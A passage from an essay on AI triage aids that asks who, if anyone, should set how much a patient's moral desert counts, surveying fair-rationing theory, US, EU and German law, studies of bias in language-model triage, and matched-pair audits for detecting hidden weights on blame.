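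Bracanović's point about consent does apply to triage. He can presume that a courier agrees to bring him a pizza, but not to be run over for his sake. Similarly, hospital staff can presume that most patients accept a queue ordered by need, but not that they accept being ranked by what the doctor on duty thinks of them. A defender of liability would answer that nobody needs an attacker's consent to put his victim first. That may be true if this view of liability is correct, but a personal setting would apply the doctor's view whether or not it was correct.

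### Four conditions for fair rationing

People who can't agree on whether merit should count may still agree on a fair way to decide. Norman Daniels, an ethicist, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed a theory of rationing for such disagreements. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions:

1. Publicity: the people who decide must make their reasons public.
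2. Relevance: the reasons must be ones that those affected can agree are relevant.
3. Revision and appeal: people must be able to challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments must be able to change it.
4. Enforcement: somebody must make sure that the decision-makers meet the first three conditions.

They add that justice limits the result, so a decision mustn't be discriminatory, however fair the process. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* explains relevance in terms of "fair-minded" people, who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. The aim is legitimacy, which is different from being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares accepting a legitimate decision to accepting a not-guilty verdict after a fair trial, even if you disagree with it.

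| Holder | Publicity | Relevant reasons | Revision and appeal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Patients would have to know who is on duty | Nobody else has to agree with hers | Usually too late for the patient | Only if the hospital checks her settings |
| Hospital | Can publish one rule | A committee can include patients | Can review its rule and hear complaints | Regulators and courts |
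| Public authority | Can publish one rule for everyone | Can hear all sides, but may not | Possible, but slow | Strongest if the duties are in law |
| Developer | Only if it discloses its defaults | Customers' wishes may count most | Patients have no direct route | Depends on customers and regulators |

The clinician does worst against the conditions, mainly because she would be writing the rule while applying it, and the conditions assume some separation between the two. People can challenge a published rule months before an emergency, but there is no time for a hearing when two patients need urgent care.

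A hospital can separate front-line clinicians from decisions about who receives care. Newdick and colleagues suggest that clinicians, managers and patient representatives draw up the framework, and that a triage team of senior doctors, perhaps with an independent member, oversee decisions about individual patients. *Ethical considerations in the allocation of critical care resources* notes that such teams could also spare front-line staff the distress of denying care to their own patients, though some people think simple criteria would be more practical. A medic working alone in an ambulance has no such team to consult, so her triage aid would need the rule built in.

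The hospital would still have to choose a weight, and averaging its clinicians' settings would be a poor way to do it because staff turnover could reverse the policy. With half of them at 0.1 and half at 0.4, the average is 0.25 and the helper always goes first. If a few people left and 60% of the remaining staff used 0.1, the average would fall to 0.22 and the thief would always go first.

Hospitals know their own beds, staff and patients, which is a good reason to let them make many rationing decisions. English courts generally leave such decisions to health bodies that follow a fair process. In a 2020 case that Newdick and colleagues describe, the High Court upheld a hospital's decision to end one patient's stay and free the space for patients with COVID-19. But the court was discussing clinical need and benefit. What an attacker owes his victim does not depend on how many ventilators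 the local hospital has, so local knowledge is a weak reason to let each hospital decide how much weight to give merit.

A public authority can give patients in both cities the same rule and announce it in advance, as the laws on organ donors do. But public bodies don't always meet the conditions. According to *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, expert panels in Ontario's programme on waiting times used similar reasons but never spelled them out or applied them consistently, and the public had no part in the decisions. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* describes stable support for Israel's national committee on health funding, partly because of its transparency. No statute obliges the committee to publish its decisions or reasons, though, so a less open committee could stop.

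A national rule can also entrench a mistake, as a binding rule requiring six months of abstinence from alcohol before a liver transplant would have done. That risk justifies a review date and supervised trials, which follow a protocol and count deaths, but it doesn't justify letting each clinician choose her own setting.

Developers have the weakest claim to choose, and they have a conflict of interest. Contissa and colleagues expected carmakers to put passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', because passengers choose which car to buy. Hospitals and armed forces, not patients, buy triage aids, and an army might well prefer an aid that favours its own soldiers.

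Whoever controls the setting, developers will still have some influence. They write the scale that turns a patient's history into a merit score, and in one of the experimental systems a technical cutoff largely determined whether the visible setting worked. A ministry that set the weight at 0.1 but left the scale to the developer would have little control over how much merit counted. Contissa and colleagues would hold a manufacturer liable if its knob allowed an illegal choice. The German commission likewise expected accountability to shift from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the rules.

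The table compares the holders, but it doesn't show that any of them should count merit. A heavy drinker who wants fair terms could accept losing a liver to someone who would live longer with it. He might accept losing a tie to a registered organ donor, since he could have registered too. He seems less likely to accept losing one because of a stranger's estimate of his character. If fair-minded people on the losing side wouldn't accept an authority's reasons for a merit weight as relevant, the authority would fail the second condition, however openly it acted.

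A triage rule based on merit is also harder to make public than one based on urgency. Once people know that attackers are treated after their victims, an attacker who can still speak has a reason to claim he was the victim. Keeping the rule secret would make it harder to exploit, but would violate the first condition, that the rule be public.

### What say can patients have?

Patients can help write the rule before they know whether they will gain or lose from it. One way is a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and recommend a policy. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* links the idea to Daniels's view that people who lose out from a decision should be able to accept the authority of those who made it. An assembly on whether patients deserve care would have to seek out people who had recovered from addiction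 and victims of violence.

Surveys show why it matters to include patients who could lose care. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, 1,998 people imagined sitting on an ethics committee with one ventilator and two patients. A patient was about 30 percentage points more likely to get the ventilator with an 80% chance of survival than with a 20% chance. Whether the patient was already using it made no difference, but someone about to lose the ventilator might have disagreed. Judgments about merit have the same limitation, because few people expect to become heavy drinkers and even fewer expect to shoot a shopkeeper.

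When two patients are competing, neither can fairly set the weight, but each can still have some say over his own case. A patient on a waiting list can correct his record and appeal. In an emergency, a conscious patient may be able to give up his place. A reckless driver, for example, might ask the surgeon to treat the pedestrian first. Staff would have to make sure he understood the risk and wasn't speaking out of shock.

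Families can also ask for an explanation. Newdick and colleagues hold that doctors must be candid with patients and relatives about how they make such decisions. If doctors each chose their own setting, a candid doctor would have to tell the thief's wife that her husband waited because of the weight the doctor had put on merit, and that the colleague who took over at eight would have treated him first.

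## Which values should be fixed, and which may vary?

A triage aid can fix some values and let its user set others, and legislators and courts have already decided whether several of them should be fixed. If a thief waited for care because of one doctor's view of thieves, his wife would have good reason to object. She would have less reason if he waited because a medic had heard voices under the rubble and gone to look for other casualties.

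### American rules on the value of a life

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bans disability discrimination in programmes that receive US federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services rewrote its regulation under that section. The text on govinfo applies the ban to the "allocation or withdrawal" of care, which includes triage. A hospital may not refuse or limit a disabled patient's treatment because of stereotypes about his disability, because it expects him to burden others, or because it considers his life less valuable. The hospital may refuse if current medical evidence shows that the treatment isn't appropriate for him.

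The regulation also covers software. When hospitals decide who gets care, they may not use any "measure, assessment, or tool" that discounts the value of a longer life because of disability. Suppose a transplant would give either of two patients ten more years, and an aid counts each year in a wheelchair as 0.7 of a year. The wheelchair user scores 7 and the other patient scores 10, so the other patient gets the organ. The regulation forbids that calculation regardless of who set the weight at 0.7.

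This protection covers more patients than the word "disability" suggests. HHS said in the Federal Register's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) that people so ill or badly injured that they need a ventilator and tube feeding would "almost certainly" count as disabled. Two patients who need the same ventilator may therefore both be protected.

The regulation doesn't protect people from every judgement about whether they deserve care. It doesn't cover a judgement based on someone being a robber, for example, because that is not a disability. ACL's *Bioethics and Equal Access Healthcare*, a US government page, likewise describes protection against judgements of a person's relative "worth" only when they are based on disability or age.

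Drinkers are a partial exception. A health care facility may not discriminate in admission or treatment against someone because of an alcohol or substance use disorder. The rule once covered only general hospitals and outpatient facilities, but HHS extended it after everyone who commented on the change supported it. An aid that ranked a man lower for being an alcoholic would probably break this rule. Moss and Siegler could reply that they would penalise him for not seeking treatment, not for the alcoholism, and a court would have to decide whether a hospital can separate the two. The rule wouldn't help someone who got drunk once and crashed his car, because he has no disorder.

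HHS also explained that hospitals can't deny health services to otherwise eligible people because of illegal drug use, even if it is current. This is the closest the regulation comes to protecting patients from judgements about their conduct.

These provisions have survived a lawsuit that 17 states filed in September 2024. The states argued, among other things, that Section 504 itself was unconstitutional, according to AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026), but later dropped that claim. On 23 September 2026, a federal judge struck down the parts of the regulation that required services for disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the provisions struck down, and those on medical treatment, the value of life and alcohol are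 not among them. The case is now closed, and the ruling affects only certain parts of the regulation, according to Hess (2026) in *AAPD Statement on Ruling Vacating Community Integration Provisions*.

### American rules on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The HHS regulation, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include any method, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. It therefore covers both paper flowcharts and AI triage aids. Triage was part of the reason for the rule. According to the National Law Review, the federal Office for Civil Rights learned of possible bias in how states used AI in their plans for rationing care during the pandemic.

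Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of the six traits as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. A merit score isn't one of the six, so a hospital could check every tool for race, sex and age, as the regulation requires, and never examine the setting for whether patients deserve care.

The general ban might still apply if merit were a proxy for a protected trait. For example, an aid that counted arrests could lower the priority of people from heavily policed neighbourhoods, and patients could argue that this was racial discrimination, but they would have to prove it. If the aid used race directly, the hospital would already have a duty to act.

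In October 2025 a federal court voided the parts of the regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force. Both HHS regulations apply to programmes that HHS funds or runs, so they don't bind army medics, for whom researchers designed the first triage aids with a setting for whether patients deserve care. Those medics come under the Geneva rules, which already forbid ranking the wounded by blame.

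### Europe's high-risk list and Germany's lost triage law

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use in Annex III. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), delayed them until 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Even then, the duties will cover how developers build and document a triage aid, not which patients it may favour. A developer could include a setting for how much a patient's deservingness counts, declare it, record every change to it and let doctors override it, and still meet those duties.

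One of the Act's outright bans comes closer to the question of whether patients deserve care. It forbids scoring people over time on their social behaviour if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting. A hospital aid that lowered a patient's priority because of old convictions might break this ban. An aid that considered only who had shot whom an hour earlier probably wouldn't, because the shooting is the reason both patients need care. The two bans that the Omnibus later added concern sexual images, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

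Germany had a law that barred hospitals from considering whether patients deserved intensive care, though its purpose was to protect disabled people. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had to protect them from discrimination if intensive care ran short. Parliament responded in 2022 (Pantazis, 2025, *Dr. Christos Pantazis zum heutigen Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*). Under section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, when an infectious disease caused a shortage, hospitals could allocate intensive care only by patients' current, short-term chance of survival. They also couldn't withdraw it from a patient already receiving it. Read literally, "only" ruled out using blame even to break a tie.

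In a decision published in November 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared section 5c of the Infection Protection Act void because it infringed doctors' freedom to practise their profession, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025). Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains that such a restriction can be lawful in principle, but that the federal parliament had no power to make this one. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners noted in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the court had not ruled on the substance, and they asked the states to agree on uniform rules. Section 5c would have excluded both disability and desert as triage criteria, whereas the 2021 decision concerned only disability.

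### Four questions to ask of a value

In civilian emergencies, then, the law says a lot about disability and very little about desert. Four questions can help decide which values a triage aid should fix where the law leaves room:

1. Does law or a professional rule settle the matter? If it does, the aid should follow that rule, and nobody should be able to change the value on the screen.
2. Can the user know the needed facts in time? If she can't, the setting will give her guesses the same force as facts.
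3. Would variation treat like patients differently? If it would, an institution should make one choice for everyone and publish it.
4. Does the value serve the patients, or the user's own moral outlook? A user's outlook is a poor reason to change what happens to somebody else.

Almost any setting can change who is treated first, so whether a setting should be adjustable depends on why two users would choose differently. Suppose that if a medic leaves her patient for ten minutes to search for others, his chance of survival falls by 15 percentage points, and that anyone she finds will gain 60 points from her help. If she thinks she has a 30% chance of finding someone, the expected gain from searching is 18 points and she should go. If she thinks the chance is 20%, the expected gain is 12 points and she should stay. Two medics with identical values could therefore make opposite choices because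 one of them has heard voices nearby. This variation is useful, unlike a difference that comes only from what each medic thinks of thieves.

The table applies the questions to ten values from the experimental aids and the studies of medics.

| Value | Settled by law or a professional rule? | Facts known in time? | Like patients treated differently? | Whom does it serve? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
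| Fairness | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Patients | Fixed high |
| Affiliation | Yes, in war | Usually | Yes | The user's own side | Fixed at zero |
| Quality of life | Partly, in the US | Seldom | Yes | Patients, if they judge it themselves | Fixed at zero between patients (close call) |
| Moral desert | Yes, in war | Seldom | Yes | Disputed | Fixed at zero (close call) |
| Saving the most lives | Partly | Roughly | Yes | Patients | Institution |
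| Protocol focus | Partly | Yes | Yes | Patients | Institution |
| Continuing care | In some countries, for ventilators | Yes | Yes | Mostly patients | Institution (close call) |
| Risk aversion | No | Roughly | Yes | Patients | Institution (close call) |
| Search or stay | No | Yes, best by the user | Mainly when the scene differs | Patients | User |
| Personal safety | Partly | Yes, best by the user | Yes | The user, whose life is at risk | User, within limits (close call) |

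### Values to fix

Fairness is the easiest value to settle, because nobody has a good reason to want less of it. The definition of low fairness in Chen and colleagues' paper refers to the "unique demands and ethical considerations" of military medicine, which makes favouritism sound like professional judgement. But the high setting can't be fixed as written, because a rule to ignore "prior actions" would implicitly settle whether conduct affects who deserves care. It might also prevent the aid from giving past organ donors their priority points. It would be clearer to fix equal treatment across groups and identities, and to deal with conduct separately.

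The weight given to a patient's affiliation should be fixed at zero. The law of war forbids a medic to favor members of her own unit, even though she usually knows who they are. Outside war, a stranger has no reason to accept a longer wait because of such a preference. If an army needs certain soldiers back on duty quickly, their commander should have to make that case openly and within the law.

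Quality of life is a harder case because patients care about it a great deal. A man may reasonably prefer an operation that saves his leg to one with a slightly better chance of saving his life. His preference is a good guide to his own treatment. The American regulation expressly lets doctors explain the implications of different treatments to disabled patients. But his preference doesn't justify anyone else giving him lower priority than a patient who will walk again. The aid should therefore be able to show each patient's likely recovery, but it should not use that information to rank patients.

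The difficult cases involve patients whom doctors expect never to regain consciousness. Some people would give such a patient lower priority for a ventilator even if he could live for years. A hospital might reach a similar result by asking what he would have wanted, but his family should answer that question, because a general weight in a triage aid can't reflect one patient's wishes.

### Values for the institution

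Protocol focus affects every other limit, though it may seem like a matter of personal style. A user who could set it low could tell the aid to make exceptions to the rules on fairness and affiliation, so the institution should decide which rules allow exceptions. A clinician still needs to be able to depart from the aid's advice when a case doesn't fit, but she should do so for that patient only and give a reason, rather than lower protocol focus for later patients.

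Saving the most lives is a reasonable aim, but people disagree about how far to take it. Suppose a field hospital has six units of blood. One casualty needs all six, and three others need two each. Most people would treat the three. The choice is harder if the first casualty is already on the operating table, or if the other three would probably live without blood. Hospitals can discuss such cases in advance, and a casualty's chances shouldn't depend on which surgeon is on duty. The published limits should include the American requirement to use medical evidence, not assumptions about disability, to judge whether a treatment suits the individual patient.

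The case for letting the user decide is stronger for continuing care. A medic halfway through stopping a bleed knows better than a committee whether she can leave. But the same setting could determine whether a patient keeps his ventilator when someone with better prospects arrives. Hu and colleagues also link continuing care to "cognitive closure", the desire for a firm answer and dislike of ambiguity. A medic who stays with her patient for that reason may be relieving her own discomfort more than helping him. The institution should set the rule for ventilators and other life support, and leave the order of short tasks to the medic.

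Whether to fix risk aversion is another close call. Suppose one plan is certain to save one casualty, and another has a 60% chance of saving two but otherwise saves nobody. The second saves 1.2 lives on average, but a cautious medic may prefer the first. Medics who chose differently would be differing in temperament, not making factual mistakes, and casualties have no reason to accept care that depends on a medic's temperament. DARPA's point that commanders want different things in different situations suggests a compromise. A commander could choose a level of risk aversion for each mission, and medics could enter how sure they were of the estimates. The choice would then stay with someone who can announce it, and the aid would still use what the medic knew.

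### Values for the user

Only two choices belong mainly to the user: whether to search or stay with her patient, and how to weigh her own safety. For the first, she may be the only person who knows how the building sounds and how stable her patient is. The service can still train her to better estimate the chances involved and review her decisions afterwards.

Personal safety fails a strict reading of the fourth question because it serves the medic and not her patients. But it doesn't express her view of what anyone else deserves, and the risk to her own life gives her a claim to choose. The limits matter because she could use safety as an excuse. For example, a medic who despised an attacker could call him dangerous and leave him until last.

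The HHS disability regulation could serve as a model. It defines a "direct threat" as a significant risk to others that changing procedures or providing aids or services can't eliminate. Under a similar standard, a medic could wait for the police to disarm an attacker before approaching him. Once they had, her safety would no longer be a reason to treat him later.

### The case for fixing desert at zero

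Adjusting triage for whether a patient deserves care does poorly on the second and third questions. Medics in an emergency seldom have the facts to judge this, and if each medic set their own weight for it, the order of treatment would depend on who was on shift.

The fourth question is less clear than it looks. A defender of liability would say that a rule favouring the victim serves her, not the medic's moral outlook, and that every triage rule helps one patient and disadvantages another. That reply is fair, at least for an attacker and his victim, but it is weaker for the broader settings researchers have built. The high-desert instruction in *ALIGN* tells the model both to reward merit and to stay within "reliable medical guidance". Much professional guidance rules merit out, so a user can't tell which part of the instruction should take priority.

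Fixing desert at zero also differs from choosing the low setting. The low-desert prompt in *ALIGN* suggests using factors unrelated to a patient's "moral conduct or contribution", so it would conflict with giving points to organ donors. A developer could check that the weight on desert was zero by running every test case twice, with the patients' moral histories swapped the second time.

### The case against zero

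Giving no weight to whether patients deserve care is itself a moral position. McMahan's argument for putting a victim ahead of the person who injured her is serious, and nobody has refuted it. A developer who fixes the weight at zero imposes the opposing view on every victim the aid ranks.

The cost to victims could be substantial. Suppose an attacker and his victim are equally ill, and each has a 75% chance of survival if treated first and 40% if treated second. Medics can tell which is which 80% of the time. These figures are invented:

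| Rule for breaking the tie | Victim's chance of survival | Attacker's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Apparent victim first | 68% | 47% |

The coin toss lowers the victim's chance of survival by more than ten percentage points and raises that of the person who shot her by the same amount, without saving more lives overall. The medics' uncertainty is also a weaker objection to favouring the victim here than when the attacker is much more badly hurt, because in an exact tie even a fairly unreliable judgement helps victims on average.

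Giving no weight to whether patients deserve care also looks inconsistent with existing laws. Israel, Singapore and the United States let some conduct affect who gets an organ. If a woman can move up a kidney list because she once gave a kidney to a stranger, someone who defends that rule could ask why a triage aid may not give a soldier any credit for carrying a comrade to safety.

Removing the setting could also hold back research and training. In the Moment needed an aid with an adjustable merit focus to measure whether medics trust one that shares theirs. A simulator might give a trainee the same cases twice, with the patients' histories swapped, and show her that she puts drinkers last without realising it. It could then show her how different weights on merit would change the order of treatment, and who would have died as a result.

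### Research tools and deployed tools

Research and training justify a setting for patients' merit, but only where nobody's treatment depends on it. In a simulation, a medic can give merit as much weight as she likes, and the worst result is a misleading finding. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction by exempting systems built and used solely for scientific research. A research version could keep the full range of settings, while the hospital version would have no setting for merit.

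The research version of an aid has to be kept separate from the version used on patients. In several of the experimental aids, the setting is only a paragraph of instructions, which a hospital could copy in a minute. The hospital's managers would need to lock the instructions, record every change and repeat the test with swapped histories after each update. A trial that runs alongside real triage is also no longer only research once clinicians can see its rankings, because they may act on them.

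Research could also change the verdict. Nobody has run simulations comparing medics' willingness to use an accurate aid fixed to give no weight to whether patients deserve care with their willingness to use one that has a published rule for ties. If many medics refused the first but accepted the second, patients might be better off with the rule.

### A public rule and a private setting

The other two arguments support a public rule more than a private setting. Someone who thinks it unjust to toss a coin between a victim and her attacker should want every victim to have priority. With an adjustable setting, only victims whose medic agreed would get it, and another medic could use the same setting to penalise a motorcyclist who wasn't wearing a helmet. Under existing law, an American who gave a kidney gets four points whoever her surgeon is, and the surgeon can't raise them to six for a donor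 he admires. An aid can apply such a law as a fixed instruction.

Triage aids should therefore give zero weight by default to whether a patient deserves care, though this default doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. A legislature could depart from it by specifying which conduct counts, what evidence is required and how much the conduct affects priority. This is practical for organ lists because officials have time to check a register. For emergencies, the most defensible rule would be narrow, and might put a victim ahead of her attacker only when they were equally ill and a medic or police officer had seen the attack.

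Even that rule would have drawbacks. If the officer mistook a passer-by for the attacker, the passer-by would wait because the state had wrongly blamed him, which is worse than losing a coin toss. In war, the rule would be unlawful. These drawbacks give a legislature reason to be reluctant, but they don't prove that every such rule would be unjust, so the arguments about desert remain closely balanced.

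## Does removing the setting remove the judgement?

A developer who wants a triage aid to ignore what patients deserve could leave out the setting, so that clinicians can't choose "high moral desert". The aid might still rank a drunk driver below the woman he hit, because its instructions, its training, his medical notes or a prediction about his behaviour can bias the language model against him.

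### Instructions and default preferences

If the menu were removed from *ALIGN*, users could still edit the instructions in a text box, and developers could still switch the target by changing one value on the command line. An administrator who wrote "protect innocent people first" into the aid's general instructions would bring the judgement back, perhaps without meaning to.

If the instructions don't cover whether patients deserve care, the aid uses the model's default preferences. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 language models in 19 configurations. Two patients needed the same kidney, and one had a history of drinking, smoking or using drugs. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Models with extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time, and models without it 24.7% of the time. Most models chose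 at random, although they generally agreed that the patient with the habit was responsible for it.

That is reassuring for anyone who doesn't want triage aids to judge who deserves care, but there were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit. Claude Haiku, with extended reasoning off, always chose at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85% of trials. It may have been responding to prognosis, because smoking made recovery harder in the hip case. Some older models strongly favoured lighter drinkers. A developer can't assume that a result for one model or disease holds for another.

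The models could also choose "decide randomly" from a list. A triage aid that has to rank patients may not have that option, so some other preference could break the tie.

### Changing only the description of the patient

Several teams have tested whether models respond to facts about patients that shouldn't affect their care. In the largest test, described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each with 32 patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. Across more than 1.7 million answers, the models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+.

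*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 500 cases and found a small effect on urgency. Only two of the nine models rated any group's urgency significantly differently, and the reported differences were increases of about 3%. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that the newer GPT-5 varied its decisions with patients' backgrounds at least as much as GPT-4o did.

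These studies show that models react to clinically irrelevant descriptions, but not that they penalise misconduct, because being unhoused is not a misdeed and a higher urgency rating is not a penalty. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested descriptions closer to the question of whether a patient deserves care, adding favourable and unfavourable versions of 32 facts, including drug use, missed appointments and recent release from jail, to 220 emergency records. For about three quarters of the facts, GPT-4o mini gave significantly different urgency ratings to the two versions. Some facts moved the rating in the same direction in both versions, so mentioning a subject at all can change the rating.

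### Blame in the medical notes

A nurse who would never use a setting for whether patients deserve care may still write that a patient "failed to" take his tablets. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. Blame is one of the main forms of this language, and *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* gives "noncompliant" as an example. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff can copy such words from note to note for years.

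The term "substance abuser" provokes more negative attitudes among clinicians than "substance use disorder" and makes appropriate treatment less likely, according to *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*.

They affect models too. For *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), clinical experts wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 passages with wording that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, without changing any vital signs or test results. In one neutral passage, a man can't always take his diuretics, which remove excess fluid, because he has difficulty getting to the pharmacy. The blaming version calls him "intermittently noncompliant" and puts his "trouble" getting there in quotation marks.

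All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes, and even a single stigmatising sentence made a significant difference. Wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, age or gender. For the cirrhosis patient, the options ranged from a reminder to take his medicine to hospital treatment and an assessment for a transplant, so blame in his notes could keep him off the transplant list. The study measured how much care the models recommended, not how they ranked patients in a queue, but a triage aid that reads the same notes could rank patients with the same bias.

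Having a model rewrite the notes in neutral language before making a decision didn't work well. Huang and colleagues tried this with the most affected model for each disease, and it helped less than having the model reason for longer, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

### Predictions that depend on past conduct

An aid can also lower a patient's priority because it predicts that he will drink again or stop taking his medicine. This is a forecast about prognosis, but it usually relies on his past behaviour. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, who defend using such forecasts, cite an early AI model that predicts harmful drinking after a liver transplant. Given one patient who will drink harmfully and one who won't, the model assigns the higher risk to the right patient 69% of the time, whereas guessing would be right half the time. That is about as accurate as the MELD score, which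 many countries use to judge how urgently patients need a liver transplant.

In their British pilot survey, more than three quarters of participants wanted future drinking and medication use to count. The survey also tested whether people treat such predictions differently from purely medical ones. Everyone read about a patient who was twice as likely as another to reject a new liver, according to an AI that was right 90% of the time, but participants were randomly given one of two causes. Of those told that the cause was his immune system, 91.9% agreed that he should have lower priority, compared with 69.8% of those told that it was his failure to take medication. If participants had mainly wanted to penalise neglect, the second figure should have been higher. But both predictions came from a genetic test, which may have made the second patient seem less to blame, and some participants may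 have doubted that anyone can predict behaviour so accurately.

The two scenarios can also test software. An aid that counts only prognosis should give both patients the same priority, because their risk is the same. Another test is to compare an aid's forecasts with results. An aid might predict that 40% of patients with a drink-driving conviction will relapse when only 25% do, while its forecasts for other patients are accurate. The extra 15 percentage points would lower those patients' priority for no medical reason. Hospitals can make this comparison only for patients who received a transplant, so they may never discover mistakes about the people they turned down.

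### Why not delete the facts?

A robbery can't lower a patient's priority if the aid is never given that information, and developers should remove such facts where they can. Who fired a gun doesn't affect how a surgeon repairs the wound. But many facts that invite blame also matter medically. The triage criteria in Zhang's study give the highest urgency to a patient who needs naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose. If a drunk patient has hit his head and is confused, the cause could be alcohol or bleeding in his brain, so staff need to know about both the drinking and the injury. Riding without a helmet makes a serious head injury more likely in a crash.

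A form with fixed boxes could record "opioids: yes" and leave out "abuser". This would convey the medical fact with less blame, but it would lose anything that didn't fit a box. The aid might also still treat opioid users differently, so developers have to test whether it uses such facts only for medical purposes.

### A matched-pair audit

The most direct test keeps the medical facts the same and changes only the blame. These are invented examples:

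| Medical fact in both versions | Version with blame | Version without blame |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot wound to the abdomen | Shot while robbing a shop | Shot while working in the shop |
| High blood alcohol and confusion | Drank all afternoon | Someone spiked his soft drinks |
| Opioid overdose that needs naloxone | Knowingly took fentanyl | Took a fake painkiller that contained fentanyl |
| Fluid build-up after missing diuretics | Didn't bother to collect them | The pharmacy had run out |

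To test a ranking, an auditor swaps the blame between two patients. Suppose a robber and a clerk have both been shot, one in the abdomen and the other in the chest. In the first version the robber has the abdominal wound, and in the second the clerk does. The robbery didn't change the order if the aid puts the chest wound first both times, but it did if the aid puts the clerk first both times.

A full audit would go like this:

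1. Write the cases with emergency doctors. Include many in which the two patients are almost equally urgent.
2. Write both versions of each case, and have a doctor who doesn't know the purpose of the test look for medical differences. When Zhang had ChatGPT draft descriptions, some contained clinically relevant information despite instructions to leave it out.
3. Change one thing at a time. A pair in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) turns a woman called Keisha into a man called DeShawn, so a different result could come from the name or the gender.
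4. Run each version several times to see whether the aid gives the same answer to the same question.
5. Swap the blame, and count how often the order changes and which patient benefits.
6. Repeat the test with the same facts in different words, including the sort of language that staff use in real notes.
7. Add a serious medical fact to some cases and check that the aid responds. Otherwise an aid that ignored everything would pass.

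Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, did a similar audit of single patients, using records of 352 children in emergency departments and adding one phrase at a time about, for example, insurance or housing. They first ran ten models five times each on the unchanged cases. They dropped one model that gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, because they couldn't have told bias from noise. As a check, they also added urgent symptoms. Their best model, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B they had trained on triage cases, raised the urgency every time they added an active seizure.

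The first step matters because a small weight on desert changes the order only in close cases. In the earlier formula, with the robber's merit at 0 and the clerk's at 1, a weight of 0.1 changes the order only when the robber's urgency exceeds the clerk's by less than 0.11. An aid with that weight would pass every test with a wider gap. An auditor can estimate a hidden weight by widening the gap until swapping the blame no longer changes the order. If that happens at a gap of 0.25, the aid is behaving as if merit had a weight of 0.2.

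### What 300 clean pairs would prove

Suppose an auditor swaps the blame in 300 independent pairs and the order never changes. The true rate of reversals could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no reversals in 300 pairs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of pairs gives approximately this limit, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without a reversal.

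The pairs have to be independent. Thirty cases in ten wordings make 300 pairs, but if the aid treats all the wordings of a case alike, they count as only 30, and the limit is about 10%. The result also applies only to cases like the ones in the audit, so an aid that passed with gunshot wounds might fail with overdoses.

Even a rate just under 1% could matter. A hospital that ranked 20,000 similar pairs a year could have nearly 200 reversals without contradicting the audit.

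If some orders do change, the auditor should check which patient benefits. Suppose 12 of the 300 change, and the patient who is not to blame benefits in 11 of them. If the direction were random, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 0.6% of the time, so blame is probably affecting the order. A split of six and six would look more like instability, which is a different fault.

### Ways to hold desert at zero

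Developers can combine several safeguards, each of which misses something.

| Safeguard | What it prevents or reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No control on the screen | A clinician choosing a weight | Edited instructions, model defaults and blame in notes |
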